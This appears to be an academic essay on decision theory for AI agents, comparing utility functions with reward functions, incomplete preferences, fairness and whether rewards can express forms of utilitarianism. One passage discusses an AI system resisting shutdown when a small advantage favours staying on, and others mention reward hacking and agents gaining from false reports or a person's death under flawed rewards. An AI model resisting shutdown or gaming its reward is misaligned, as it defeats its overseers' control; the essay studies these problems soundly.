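Suppose "the lamp is lit and someone is reading by it" has a probability of 0.3 and a value of 8, and "the lamp is lit and nobody is there" has a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0. Then "the lamp is lit" must have a value of (0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 0)/0.4 = 6. We could split each case further, say by what the reader is reading, and the same calculation would apply, so the agent never has to describe a world completely and score it.

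This handles the button. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never push, 1/4 that it will push on day 1, 1/8 on day 2 and so on. The value of its situation is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After one day without a push, the probability that it ever will has fallen to 1/3, and the value to about −3.3. After three days the figures are 1/9 and about −7.8. Pushing now is worth 10, so the agent pushes at once. Each of these numbers is easy to compute, although the utility function on worlds is not computable. (A history-dependent reward works similarly here. Without a discount, a reward of 20 for the first push expresses the same preference, and the agent can compute it at every step.)

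Demski would go further and replace the Jeffrey–Bolker rule with logical induction, which lets an agent revise its expectations in any way that is not too easy for a bettor to exploit. He admits that, if waiting has some benefit, such an agent could put off pushing the button forever while always believing that it would soon push it. He considers this a problem to solve in alignment research.

A reviewer whose response was published with the post agrees that preferences need a better vocabulary than physics, but considers the remedy unfinished because someone would still have to specify the language of the propositions and how their values change with observation. The reviewer also argues that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that replaces ordinary expectations with a cautious kind, solves the problem of changing physics and keeps a utility function. The reviewer doubts that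 we need uncomputable utilities, or that expectations are often computable when the utility is not. The expectation can be computed in the button example because the probabilities follow a simple pattern. Still, Demski's argument shows that an agent can act on a utility without being able to calculate it for a whole world. This also answers the objection that utilities over worlds should be rejected because no agent could evaluate one.

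### Gaps in preferences

The Jeffrey–Bolker framework keeps the axiom of completeness, under which an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. The economist Robert Aumann criticised this axiom in 1962 as too demanding. He showed that without it, a utility function can still give the higher number to whichever option the agent prefers. But the function also ranks pairs on which the agent has no view, so we can't recover the agent's preferences from it.

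Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, explains how to tell a preferential gap from indifference. If someone is indifferent between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg will make her prefer the egg. She has a preferential gap if she still prefers neither after the dollar is added.

No utility function can represent the preferences of someone who prefers an egg and a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between either of these and an album. Having no preference would mean that u(egg) = u(album) and u(egg and dollar) = u(album). The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, which contradicts her preference for having both. More generally, *Why Not Subagents?* states that no utility function can represent someone's preferences if they prefer one option to another and have no preference between either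 of them and a third.

A set of utility functions can express it. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows that removing completeness from a standard list of axioms leaves preferences that such a set represents. Roughly, she prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose one function measures market value and the other sentimental value:

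| Option | Market value | Sentimental value |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 0 |
| Egg and a dollar | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| Album | 0 | 10 |

Adding a dollar to the egg raises both of its numbers, so she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. But the album still has more sentimental value, so she still has no preference between the album and the egg with the dollar.

Reward functions have the same limitation as utility functions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that anyone who uses a Markov reward must accept completeness, and so must measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale.

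### Whether a gap can cost the agent anything

The usual defence of completeness is another money-pump argument. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines such arguments for all the vNM axioms. In each, an agent that violates the axiom but is otherwise rational pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

In the money-pump argument for completeness, the woman starts with the egg and the dollar. A trader offers to swap them for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. She has no preference against either swap. If she makes both, she has lost a dollar.

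Thornley replies that the agent's preferences don't require her to make both swaps. She can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. After swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, she would then refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so refusing doesn't leave her with something she likes less.

This policy never requires her to choose against her preferences, provided that they are transitive and she knows in advance what she will be offered. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B, which is worse than A, and C. The policy requires her to choose C, which would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and she would have kept A because she knew that both later options were worse. If she doesn't know the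 offers in advance, any loss may be due to her ignorance, which can also cause losses for someone with complete preferences.

AI safety researchers had often cited theorems as proof that an agent either maximises expected utility or pursues a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Thornley examines these theorems and finds that none proves it. The vNM theorem isn't about losses. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes completeness. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they give an agent with incomplete preferences no reason to obey those axioms.

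Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal treatment of incomplete preferences. Its main condition is that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which holds exactly when the preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many decision theorists require only that a rational agent's preferences could be extended in this way.

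The best reply to Thornley is that an agent following his policy fills in its missing preferences as it makes choices. Once it has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, for example, it treats the album as better than the egg alone. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* similarly objected to Petersen that the agent there completes all its preferences at the first step.

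Thornley and his opponents are answering different questions. Thornley is right that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid the money pump's loss, so the money pump doesn't prove that preferences must be complete. His opponents are right that on any one occasion its choices may look like those of an agent without gaps. But an agent with gaps might choose an album over an egg and a dollar today and make the opposite choice next week, and no single ranking without ties would predict both.

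The dispute matters in practice because some researchers want an AI system to have a preference gap between being shut down and continuing to run, meaning that it prefers neither, even when one has a small advantage. If it were merely indifferent, any small advantage of staying on would make it resist shutdown. If the system tends to complete its preferences, however, the protection provided by the gap may disappear.

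The data that developers use to train AI systems on human preferences can hide preference gaps, where a person finds two options incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers usually make people choose between two answers without letting them say the two are incomparable. Someone who finds an egg and an album incomparable might pick each half the time, and do the same when the egg comes with a dollar. A model fitted to her choices would represent her as indifferent between the two items but careless about dollars. The paper calls current alignment procedure "flawed from the start" for this reason. That seems too strong, since many comparisons involve no gap, but where there is one, collecting more forced choices won't reveal it.

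Preference gaps cause another problem when chance is involved. Suppose the woman has a third option, a watch worth 4 on both measures. The egg has a higher market value than the watch but a lower sentimental value, and the album is the reverse, so she prefers neither to the watch. But a fair coin toss between the egg and the album has an expected value of 5 on both measures, so she would give up the watch for the toss even though she prefers neither prize to the watch.

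*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that preferences that are incomplete over a rich enough range of options cannot satisfy both independence and negative dominance. Negative dominance is the principle that you should prefer one lottery to another only if you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

### Fair chances

Independence also conflicts with a common idea of fairness. Peter Diamond raised this problem in 1967 as an objection to Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose a doctor has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally. Being impartial, she is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben. But she thinks tossing a coin is better than either, because it gives both patients a chance.

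A doctor who is indifferent between giving a kidney to Ann and giving it to Ben, but prefers a coin toss to either, violates independence. If each option is mixed half and half with "Ann gets the kidney", the first mixture gives Ann the kidney for certain and the second is the coin toss. Independence requires the doctor to be indifferent between the mixtures because she is indifferent between the original options, but she prefers the toss. If Ann's getting the kidney and Ben's getting it each have utility k, the toss has expected utility ½k + ½k = k. No utility function over who gets the kidney can rank the toss above both sure outcomes, because the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs.

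The preference also causes trouble after the toss, as the economist Mark Machina later pointed out with a similar case. If the coin favours Ann, the doctor can either give Ann the kidney or toss again. If the doctor cares only about who gets the kidney and with what chance, she should prefer a new toss to giving it to Ann, just as she did before, so she would never stop tossing.

The standard reply, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* covers in its own section, is to redescribe the outcomes. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "the doctor simply gives Ann the kidney" become different outcomes. Suppose it is worth 1 for either patient to get the kidney after a toss, and 0.8 for either to get it without one. The toss is then worth 1, more than either direct choice, which matches the doctor's preference. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favor, giving her the kidney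 is worth 1, so a second toss would gain nothing. The doctor's preferences satisfy independence, and the utility function treats the patients alike.

This captures what the doctor cares about, but the same method can make any preferences look consistent. The woman with the fruit could call an apple that replaces a banana a different outcome from an apple that she trades for chocolate, and her preferences would no longer be circular. Even the task of pressing with a probability of at least one half has a utility function if the outcome includes the probability with which the agent pressed. The theorem also requires preferences over every lottery, including one that gives "Ann wins a fair toss" for certain, and it is hard to say what that lottery would be.

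The philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other. This rule allows the distinction in the example of the doctor's toss and probably excludes the one in the fruit example. But the axioms don't determine which distinctions are reasonable, so they restrict preferences only after someone has made that ethical judgement.

For an artificial agent, the redescription also requires in practice that the toss be part of the history. If the robot arm randomizes internally to choose which patient gets the kidney, the history contains only the fact that Ann received it, as if the arm had favoured her from the start. Neither a reward nor a utility function over histories can distinguish the two cases. If the arm instead tosses a coin in front of its camera, a utility function over histories can take the toss into account. A Markov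 reward can too, once the state has one extra bit for whether a fair toss decided who gets the kidney.

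## Whether reward can express utilitarianism

A utilitarian judges an outcome by the welfare of everyone in it, usually by the total or the average. Many people hold this as a goal, so it is a fair test of the reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues set out to settle for goals of every kind. In the LessWrong discussion that produced the appeal to simplicity, the defender of utility theory claimed that rewards cannot express utilitarianism. This is true of only some versions of utilitarianism.

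### Windows on time and windows on people

The exchange began when a critic of utility functions suggested that rewards would make everything clearer. The critic argued that utility functions are poorly suited to sequences of decisions if outcomes are states, and that every behaviour maximises some utility function if outcomes are histories. Reward functions, by contrast, are designed for sequences of decisions.

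This reason is weaker than it looks, because rewards can be empty in the same way. Shah's construction, which assigns 1 to each action that matches the policy and 0 to every other action, is a Markov reward for any policy that depends only on the current state.

The defender objected that people usually take a reward to be something the agent observes, and that rewards seemed unable to express some coherent preferences, such as utilitarianism. The second objection mattered more, because the defender valued utility theory as a way for us to state what we want.

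The defender suggested replacing rewards with a utility that is a weighted sum of local values. This is like sliding a window over the history of the world, scoring whatever appears in it at each position, and adding up the scores. The sum is an ordinary return if the window covers everybody at one time step, and the utilitarian's sum if it covers one person's whole life. If the window contains nobody, the score is 0 or some other default. A person's score could measure happiness, flourishing or how far she gets what she wants.

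Suppose Ann lives for the first two steps, Ben for all three, and Cara only for the last:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 5 | | 9 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Cara | | | 7 | 7 |
| Everyone | 7 | 7 | 13 | 27 |

The bottom row has the scores from the time window, and the right-hand column has the scores from the person window. Both add up to 27 because they combine the same six numbers in a different order.

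The critic replied that if rewards need not be observable, the reward at each step can be the net happiness at that step, and a utilitarian is then someone who maximises the return. The defender said that this removed most of the complaint, but still objected that, under the theory of relativity, there is no single clock for the whole world.

### Total welfare as a return

For total utilitarianism the critic is right, although the reply needs some conditions that the exchange left unstated.

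The reward has to depend on facts that the agent may never observe. Another commenter cared about the welfare of strangers in Mumbai without expecting ever to learn how they were doing. As with the lamp in the other building, an agent can plan for such a reward by averaging over its beliefs, but it may be unable to learn. According to *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, this can happen even if the agent can recover from every mistake. Kosoy's remedy of giving the same reward to situations that no experiment can tell apart would change the goal. If no test could show which of two animals was in pain, the reward could not depend on whether the right one got the painkiller. A utility function over worlds keeps the goal, but it doesn't help the agent learn either, because the difficulty comes from caring about something undetectable.

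The sum must also be undiscounted, because a discount gives less weight to people who live later. In a run of known length, the designer can set γ to 1 or cancel the discount as in the button task. Neither method works for an endless future, where no function of any kind is both impartial and sensitive.

The rewards must account for all the welfare that the agent's actions affect, including after the agent stops acting. Suppose a robot plants an orchard and wears out at step 100, and people eat the fruit from step 200 onwards. If the rewards stop when the robot does, it gets no reward for planting. The designer can keep adding rewards after the robot's last action, or can reward the robot at its last step for the welfare it has made likely. The welfare of people who died before the robot started can be left out, because it adds the same amount to every option.

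The default for an empty window matters when the agent affects how many people exist, because adding a constant to every life's score can then reverse the ranking of outcomes. If the same people exist whatever the agent does, the constant changes nothing. For example, ten people with a lifetime welfare of 8 each have a total of 80, and thirty people with 3 each have a total of 90, so the larger population ranks higher. Critical-level utilitarianism holds that creating a life is an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 2, we subtract 2 from every life, the totals become 60 and 30, and the smaller population ranks higher. A Markov reward can express this view by subtracting 2 at the step when a person is born, but the designer has to make an ethical choice about where to set the threshold.

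*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) goes much further than the critic did, arguing that an AI relying on reinforcement learning will reason about itself, its environment and other agents as an act utilitarian, someone who judges each action by its consequences for total welfare. This confuses the form of an objective with its content. A reinforcement learning agent judges actions by an expected sum, but it adds up whatever the designer chose to reward. An arm that earns 1 for every press adds up presses, regardless of anyone's welfare. It would be a utilitarian only if its reward were net happiness or something close to it.

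The paper is more useful when it compares old objections to utilitarianism with current problems in AI safety, such as misspecified objectives, harmful side effects and reward hacking. In any sum, a large enough gain in some terms outweighs a loss in another. If the reward is total reported happiness, an agent will accept great misery for one person in exchange for a million people reporting that they are slightly happier, and it will accept false reports too. Critics often object that utilitarianism itself permits such misery, but the agent accepts false reports because its reward measures welfare badly.

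### Relativity and the shared clock

"Net happiness at each step" assumes that a step is the same moment for everybody. In special relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the observer's motion. The defender concluded that anyone who designs an agent around a sequence of world states has built in an assumption about time that a rational agent doesn't need. The defender admitted that this was pedantic, and was objecting to the idea that every rational agent fits the POMDP model, not to agents with an internal state.

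The critic didn't see why a theory of agents' goals should follow fundamental physics, since people mostly think in terms of ordinary moments and can still reason about relativity when they have to. A third commenter said that no real agent could think in terms of detailed world states anyway, so relativity was a minor problem by comparison.

When two clocks move at a relative speed v, the times they give for events a distance L apart can differ by up to about vL/c², where c is the speed of light. For people on opposite sides of the Earth, the difference between a clock on the ground and one on an airliner is less than 40 billionths of a second. For a colony at the nearest star, the Earth's motion around the Sun makes a difference of almost four hours.

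Total happiness doesn't depend on which clock we use, as long as we count the time that people live through. However we divide the history of the world into time slices, each moment of each life falls into exactly one slice, so the slices add up to the same total. A traveller at 80% of the speed of light ages six years while ten years pass on Earth, so a reward that uses the Earth's clock should count six years of her happiness over those ten years.

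With a discount, the choice of clock can change the agent's decision. Suppose an agent can improve Ann's life on Earth or, by the same amount, Ben's life near a distant star, and no signal could travel from either improvement to the other. Which improvement comes first then depends on the clock. A discounted return gives more weight to the earlier one, so the designer's choice of clock determines whom the agent helps. The same problem affects any reward that compares people at the same moment, such as a penalty for inequality at each step.

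So relativity is a good objection to discounted totals but a weak one to the undiscounted total that the critic needed. Utility functions over worlds still have a small theoretical advantage, because general relativity allows universes in which no clock can put all events in order. In such a universe, a sum over people might make sense even though a sum over steps would not.

### The average over everyone who ever lives

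The defender mentioned average and total utilitarianism together, as if a sum over people could express both. The average is much harder to express.

Suppose one person has lived and died with a lifetime welfare of 10, and an agent can now bring about a second life with a welfare of 6. Doing so lowers the average from 10 to 8. If the first life had been at 2, it would have raised the average from 2 to 4. Whether adding the second life is harmful or beneficial therefore depends on how well the first one went.

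A Markov reward can't reproduce this if the state describes only the people now alive. It assigns a number b to creating the second life and n to not creating it. The first case requires n > b, and the second requires b > n. Both cases can arise in a single environment. If the first life is equally likely to turn out at 10 or 2, the best policy creates the second life only after a 2, for an expected average of (10 + 4)/2 = 7. No Markov reward makes this policy better than all the others, because b and n stay the same whatever the first life was like.

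The person-sized window fails for the same reason. A life at 6 gets the same score whoever lived before it, so adding it is either always an improvement or never one. The average of N lives is a weighted sum in which each life has a weight of 1/N, and nobody can fix those weights in advance because N depends on how many people end up existing. So the defender's alternative to rewards can't express average utilitarianism either, unless the number of people is fixed.

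State augmentation does work. Let the state include the number of people so far, n, and the total of their lifetime welfare, T. Adding a life at w changes the average by

(T + w)/(n + 1) − T/n = (w − T/n)/(n + 1),

and the designer makes this change the reward. With w = 6, the reward is −2 after a life at 10 and +2 after a life at 2. (If welfare accumulates during a life, the reward at each step is again the change in T/n.) The memory is small compared with a list of everyone's welfare, but it isn't trivial. For up to 1,000 people with whole-number lifetime scores from 0 to 100, there are about 50 million combinations of n and T.

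The formula also shows that people who died before the run began now matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit treated this as an objection to average utilitarianism itself, since research into ancient Egypt surely can't be relevant to whether to have a child today. Under average utilitarianism, the value of a new life depends on lives that are already over, which is also why the Markov reward fails.

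In practice the dependence may be slight, because more than 100 billion people have lived and one agent's choices will usually hardly change T/n. We can then replace T/n with a constant c and reward each new life with w − c. This is the critical-level reward with the historical average as the threshold. This Markov reward ranks options almost exactly as the average does until the agent affects enough lives to shift the average. The designer would still have to estimate c without knowing how happy people were in the past.

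Another shortcut is to reward the average welfare of the people alive at each step, which is also Markov, but an agent with this objective can gain from a person's death. Suppose Ann has a welfare of 10 at each of two steps and Ben has 4. If both live throughout, the rewards are 7 and 7, for a return of 14. If Ben dies painlessly after the first step, the rewards are 7 and 10, for a return of 17. Averaging lifetime welfare over everyone who ever lives ranks these outcomes the other way, because Ben still counts after he dies. That average is (20 + 8)/2 = 14 if both live throughout and (20 + 4)/2 = 12 if Ben dies early.

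### Equality between whole lives

The number of people can also stay fixed and still leave a reward on single steps with too little information. Suppose that in each of two periods, either Ann or Ben has a welfare of 10 and the other has 0. Total welfare is 20 whoever gets the good periods. Someone who cares about equality between whole lives would prefer Ann and Ben to take turns, and can express this by adding up the square roots of lifetime welfare:

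| Who has 10 in each period | Ann's lifetime | Ben's lifetime | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, then Ben | 10 | 10 | 20 | 6.32 |
| Ben, then Ann | 10 | 10 | 20 | 6.32 |
| Ann both times | 20 | 0 | 20 | 4.47 |
| Ben both times | 0 | 20 | 20 | 4.47 |

No sum of rewards that depend only on current welfare can rank these four histories correctly. Let A be the reward in the second period if Ann has the 10, and B the reward if Ben has it. "Ann, then Ben" must rank above "Ann both times". The first period is the same in both, so its reward cancels, and B must be larger than A. But "Ben, then Ann" must also rank above "Ben both times", which by the same reasoning requires A to be larger than B, a contradiction.

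The proof allows a different reward function for each period and any discount. For example, a reward that favours Ben in the second period ranks the first pair correctly but not the second. The proof doesn't depend on the square root either, since any preference for taking turns in both pairs leads to the same contradiction.

The contradiction disappears if the reward may depend on the state before the step as well as the state after it, as R(s, a, s′) can, because with only two periods such a reward covers the whole history. It returns if we insert a period between them in which both people have 0. The lifetimes stay the same, but no single step now connects the two good periods. In general, a window k steps wide fails once k − 1 such periods lie in between, so no fixed width is enough for this preference. The defender had mentioned that windows could cover several time steps, and thought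 this usually unimportant.

Utilitarians can face this problem even if they don't value equality for its own sake. If everyone is cautious and maximises the expected square root of their own lifetime welfare, the last column of the table gives Harsanyi's sum with equal weights. A utilitarian who accepts his argument would then have a goal that no reward on current welfare can express.

The person-sized window can express this preference by scoring each life by the square root of its welfare. A history-dependent reward can express it too. If a person has had a welfare of L so far and gains w, the reward is √(L + w) − √L. Ann's first good period then earns 3.16 and her second only 1.31, while a first good period for Ben would earn 3.16. To make this reward Markov, the state needs a running total for every living person, which would be about eight billion numbers for the Earth's present population,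 compared with two extra numbers for the average. The state can drop a person's total when she dies, because her term in the sum no longer changes.

The person-sized window, which scores each life and adds up the scores, fails in other cases, and the proof is the same with people and periods exchanged. Suppose someone objects only to inequality between people at the same moment. If Ann and Ben each get one good period, this person prefers that they get it at the same time. "Both early" must score higher than "Ann early, Ben late", so Ben's life must score higher if his good period comes early. But "both late" must also score higher than "Ann late, Ben early", so Ben's life must score higher if his good period comes late. No sum over lives can satisfy both conditions, but a reward at each step could express the preference by penalising the gap between Ann and Ben at that step.

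Preferences about what happens after death are also a problem. Suppose welfare means getting what you want, and Ann wants people to look after her garden when she is gone. Part of her welfare then depends on what happens after she dies, so any period that covers only her life leaves it out. A reward on steps can include it if the state records her wish.

If a vNM utility is both a sum over steps and a sum over people, it must be a sum over single moments of single lives. If Ben's life is fixed and only Ann's varies, the part of the sum over steps that varies is a sum of one number for each period of Ann's life. The value of her life is therefore the sum of the values of its moments, and the same holds for Ben. Total utilitarianism has this form if welfare adds up over a life, which is why the critic's reply works for it.

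The defender's claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. If the state describes only the present, a Markov reward cannot express average utilitarianism over everyone who ever lives, or a utilitarianism that values lives as wholes. The person-sized window does better than a Markov reward for whole lives, but not for the average. In a finite run, a history-dependent reward can express all of these views, so the defender's case against rewards depends on excluding the past from the state.

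## What a reward on single steps can express: theorems of 2019 to 2023

A Markov reward cannot express some utilitarian goals, because under those goals the value of a step depends on lives that are already over. How general this limit is depends on exactly which preferences such a reward can express. Between 2019 and 2023, three papers addressed this question by adding axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, and Abel and colleagues addressed it by studying tasks that a designer might want to set.

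### Discounts that vary from step to step

The vNM axioms don't involve time, so a designer who wants utility to be a sum of rewards over steps needs a further assumption, and usually also assumes a fixed discount factor. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a fixed discount factor is too restrictive, using the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever. The cliff has three parallel paths, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50 for an agent that never leaves them. The agent can jump down to the next path but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to four walks that include jumps. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit those four walks and the path worth 50 give the paths worth 100 and 0 utilities of −30 and −20. The order of these two paths is reversed, and the same happens for every γ below 1.

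A smaller example shows why one fixed discount may not be enough. Suppose a path is worth F to an agent that follows it forever. Under a fixed discount γ, each step along it earns F(1 − γ), so if leaving now is worth x, walking one more step first is worth F(1 − γ) + γx. On a path worth 100, suppose leaving now is worth 60 and leaving one step later is worth 70. Then 70 = 100(1 − γ) + 60γ, so γ = 0.75. On a path worth 0, suppose leaving now is worth 80 and leaving one step later is worth 70. Then 70 = 80γ, so γ = 0.875. No single discount fits both judgements, though neither seems irrational.

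Pitis therefore lets the discount depend on the state and the action, and derives this form from seven axioms, four of which are a version of the vNM axioms. The outcomes are what Pitis calls prospects, each made up of a starting state and the policy that the agent follows from there. Unlike a history, a prospect includes the risks that an agent took without coming to harm. Pitis also assumes that the ranking of prospects doesn't depend on the time or on what happened earlier. Where this assumption fails, the designer can make it hold by merging equivalent histories into new states, much as Haskell did later.

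The other three axioms concern planning:

- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: if two policies lead to exactly the same process from some state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for what to do after an action in the same way before and after it takes that action.
- Impatience, in a mild form: the agent discounts the future in the long run.

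Dynamic consistency produces a reward and a discount. The agent's rankings before and after an action both have vNM utilities, which are unique up to scale and zero point. If the rankings agree, the utility before the action must be a constant plus a positive multiple of the expected utility after it. The constant is the reward for that action in that state, and the multiple is the discount. This argument doesn't require the multiple to be below 1. For example, a discount of 1.1 at one step is acceptable if the next is 0.8, because together they multiply future utility by 0.88.

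A designer who cares only about the best policy can keep a fixed discount. Pitis proves that there is a unique MDP with a fixed γ below 1 whose optimal values equal the true utilities of the best policy. Its reward for an action is the utility of that action followed by the best continuation, minus γ times the expected utility of that continuation. The Bellman equation then gives the true utilities. Other policies can still get wrong values, so the full ranking may be wrong.

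### Alice's task and Bob's reward

Abel and colleagues describe a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice first decides what she wants, and then looks for a reward function that conveys it. She may know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive. The environment is a finite MDP without its reward function, and the discount is fixed in advance. The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. Alice's task can take three forms:

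1. A set of acceptable policies. Each of them must have a higher expected return from the starting state than every other policy. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie with each other.
2. An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
3. An ordering of histories of a given length. Alice might want Bob to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least a subgoal in under twenty.

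For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. (Abel and Ho later summarised the result for acceptable policies as holding in any finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses every such task.)

Suppose the robot arm alternates between a red and a blue station, whatever it does, and can press a button or wait at each. Alice wants it to press at one station and wait at the other, and doesn't mind which. Let action 1 be pressing and action 2 waiting, and let V₁₂ be the expected return of pressing at red and waiting at blue. The acceptable policies then have returns V₁₂ and V₂₁, and the unacceptable ones V₁₁ and V₂₂. Each return is the sum of what the arm earns at red and what it earns at blue:

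V₁₂ + V₂₁ = [red(press) + blue(wait)] + [red(wait) + blue(press)]

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = [red(press) + blue(press)] + [red(wait) + blue(wait)]

Here red(press) is the discounted total from pressing at every visit to the red station, and the other terms are defined the same way. The same four terms appear in both lines, so V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, V₁₂ + V₂₁ would be larger, so no choice of rewards or discount can achieve this. Abel and colleagues compare the task to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

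The task is still inexpressible if the arm's actions also affect where it goes next, although returns no longer split into a red part and a blue part. Suppose some reward makes "press at red, wait at blue" optimal. If "wait at red, press at blue" is also optimal, then both actions are optimal at both stations and all four policies tie. If it isn't optimal, then by the policy improvement theorem, a standard result about MDPs, we can change its action at one of the stations and get a policy that is at least as good. The new policy presses at both stations or waits at both, so an unacceptable policy does at least as well as an acceptable one.

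By the same reasoning, if a Markov reward can express a set of acceptable policies, Alice must be able to turn any policy in the set into any other by changing one action at a time without leaving the set. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails this test. Its four acceptable policies, one for each direction, differ from each other in every square, so changing a single action produces a policy outside the set.

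Requiring all acceptable policies to have the same return rules out more tasks. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except waiting at both stations. A reward of 1 for each press and 0 for each wait gives that policy a lower return than the other three. But if she also wants the other three to tie, so that V₁₁ = V₁₂ = V₂₁, then the unacceptable policy must have the same return too, because V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁ − V₁₁.

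The other counterexample involves a state that the agent never reaches. Suppose the arm starts at the red station and stays there as long as it waits. Alice accepts only the policy "wait at red, and press if you are ever at blue". This policy produces the same history as "wait at red, and wait if you are ever at blue", so every reward function gives both policies the same return. Pitis's axiom about unrealisable actions excludes such preferences.

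Alice could have a good reason for her preference, since she may not trust her model of the environment and may want the arm to do the right thing if something knocks it to blue. But then she assigns some probability to the arm reaching blue, and she should include that probability in her model. Even if it is one in a million, a reward for pressing at blue makes the acceptable policy better than the other. The example therefore seems to me a much weaker objection to rewards than the XOR task.

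### Testing whether a task has a reward

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward function if one exists and otherwise report that there is none. The algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description. They use the fact that a policy's return is a linear function of the rewards, where each reward is weighted by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Suppose the arm starts at red, alternates between the stations and always presses. With γ = 0.9, its discounted number of presses is 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … ≈ 5.26 at red and about 4.74 at blue. Its return is therefore about 5.26 times the reward for a press at red plus 4.74 times the reward for a press at blue.

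Each requirement that one policy outperform another is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, finds the rewards that satisfy them all by the largest margin. If that margin is zero, no reward function expresses the task.

An environment with 20 states and 3 actions has about 3.5 billion policies, so comparing every acceptable policy with every unacceptable one would take too long. The algorithm for acceptable policies compares them only with their neighbours, which are policies that differ from one of them in a single state. Each policy in this environment has 40 neighbours. If the acceptable policies do better than all their unacceptable neighbours, they also do better than every other unacceptable policy. A series of single-state changes that never make the policy worse can turn any of those other policies into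 an optimal one, and the series must pass through an unacceptable neighbour before entering the acceptable set.

The algorithms work only if rewards can take any value. If Alice may use only a few values, such as 0 and 1, deciding whether any such reward expresses a given ordering of policies is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Alice can also look for one reward that works in several environments by combining their inequalities. But a task may have a reward that works in each environment and none that works in all of them. In one of the paper's examples, the acceptable policies take action 1 in state s₁ and action 2 in state s₂. In one environment, action 1 keeps Bob where he is and action 2 moves him to the other state, so these policies bring him to s₁ and keep him there. In the other environment the effects are swapped, so the same policies bring him to s₂ and keep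 him there. A reward that depends only on the state can't be higher in s₁ for one environment and higher in s₂ for the other. If the reward can also depend on the action, giving 1 for the right action in each state works in both environments. Abel and colleagues proved the result only for rewards on states, though they suspect similar cases exist for rewards on actions.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, they sampled sets of acceptable policies at random, 200 for each data point. The environments usually had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount of 0.95. The experiments varied six features, including the number of states, the discount and how much the acceptable policies differed from each other. In nearly every setting, there were sets that no reward function could express. Rewards could express more sets when the acceptable policies didn't have to tie, and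 fewer as the policies became more varied. We would expect the second trend from the check on single changes, because policies that differ in many states need many acceptable policies in between. A random set of policies is unlikely to resemble anything a designer would want, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real tasks are inexpressible.

A second experiment used the textbook grid with a goal and a fire, and gave each move a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they chose a move that could not end in it even if it slipped, and relied on slips to make progress. Abel and colleagues trained a standard learner, Q-learning, for 250 episodes of ten steps and repeated this 50 times. With the reward their algorithm designed, the learner quickly found one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal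 and −1 for the fire, it settled on behaviour that did not quite match the acceptable policies, because that reward makes somewhat different policies optimal. The comparison favours the designed reward, because the algorithm was given the same acceptable policies that were used to judge the result.

### Memoryless preferences

Abel and colleagues suspected that axioms could characterise the inexpressible tasks precisely. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) take this approach, with finite histories as the outcomes. They add one axiom, memorylessness, to the vNM axioms. It requires that the agent's ranking of lotteries over continuations from a given state must not depend on the history that led to that state.

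Memorylessness and the vNM axioms hold exactly when the utility of a history has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h),

where t is the first step, h is everything after it, and an empty history has a utility of 0. The number r(t) is a reward, and m(t) is a positive multiplier on the rest. The proof resembles the argument from dynamic consistency. Because putting t in front doesn't change the ranking of continuations, the utility with t in front is a rescaled version of the utility without it.

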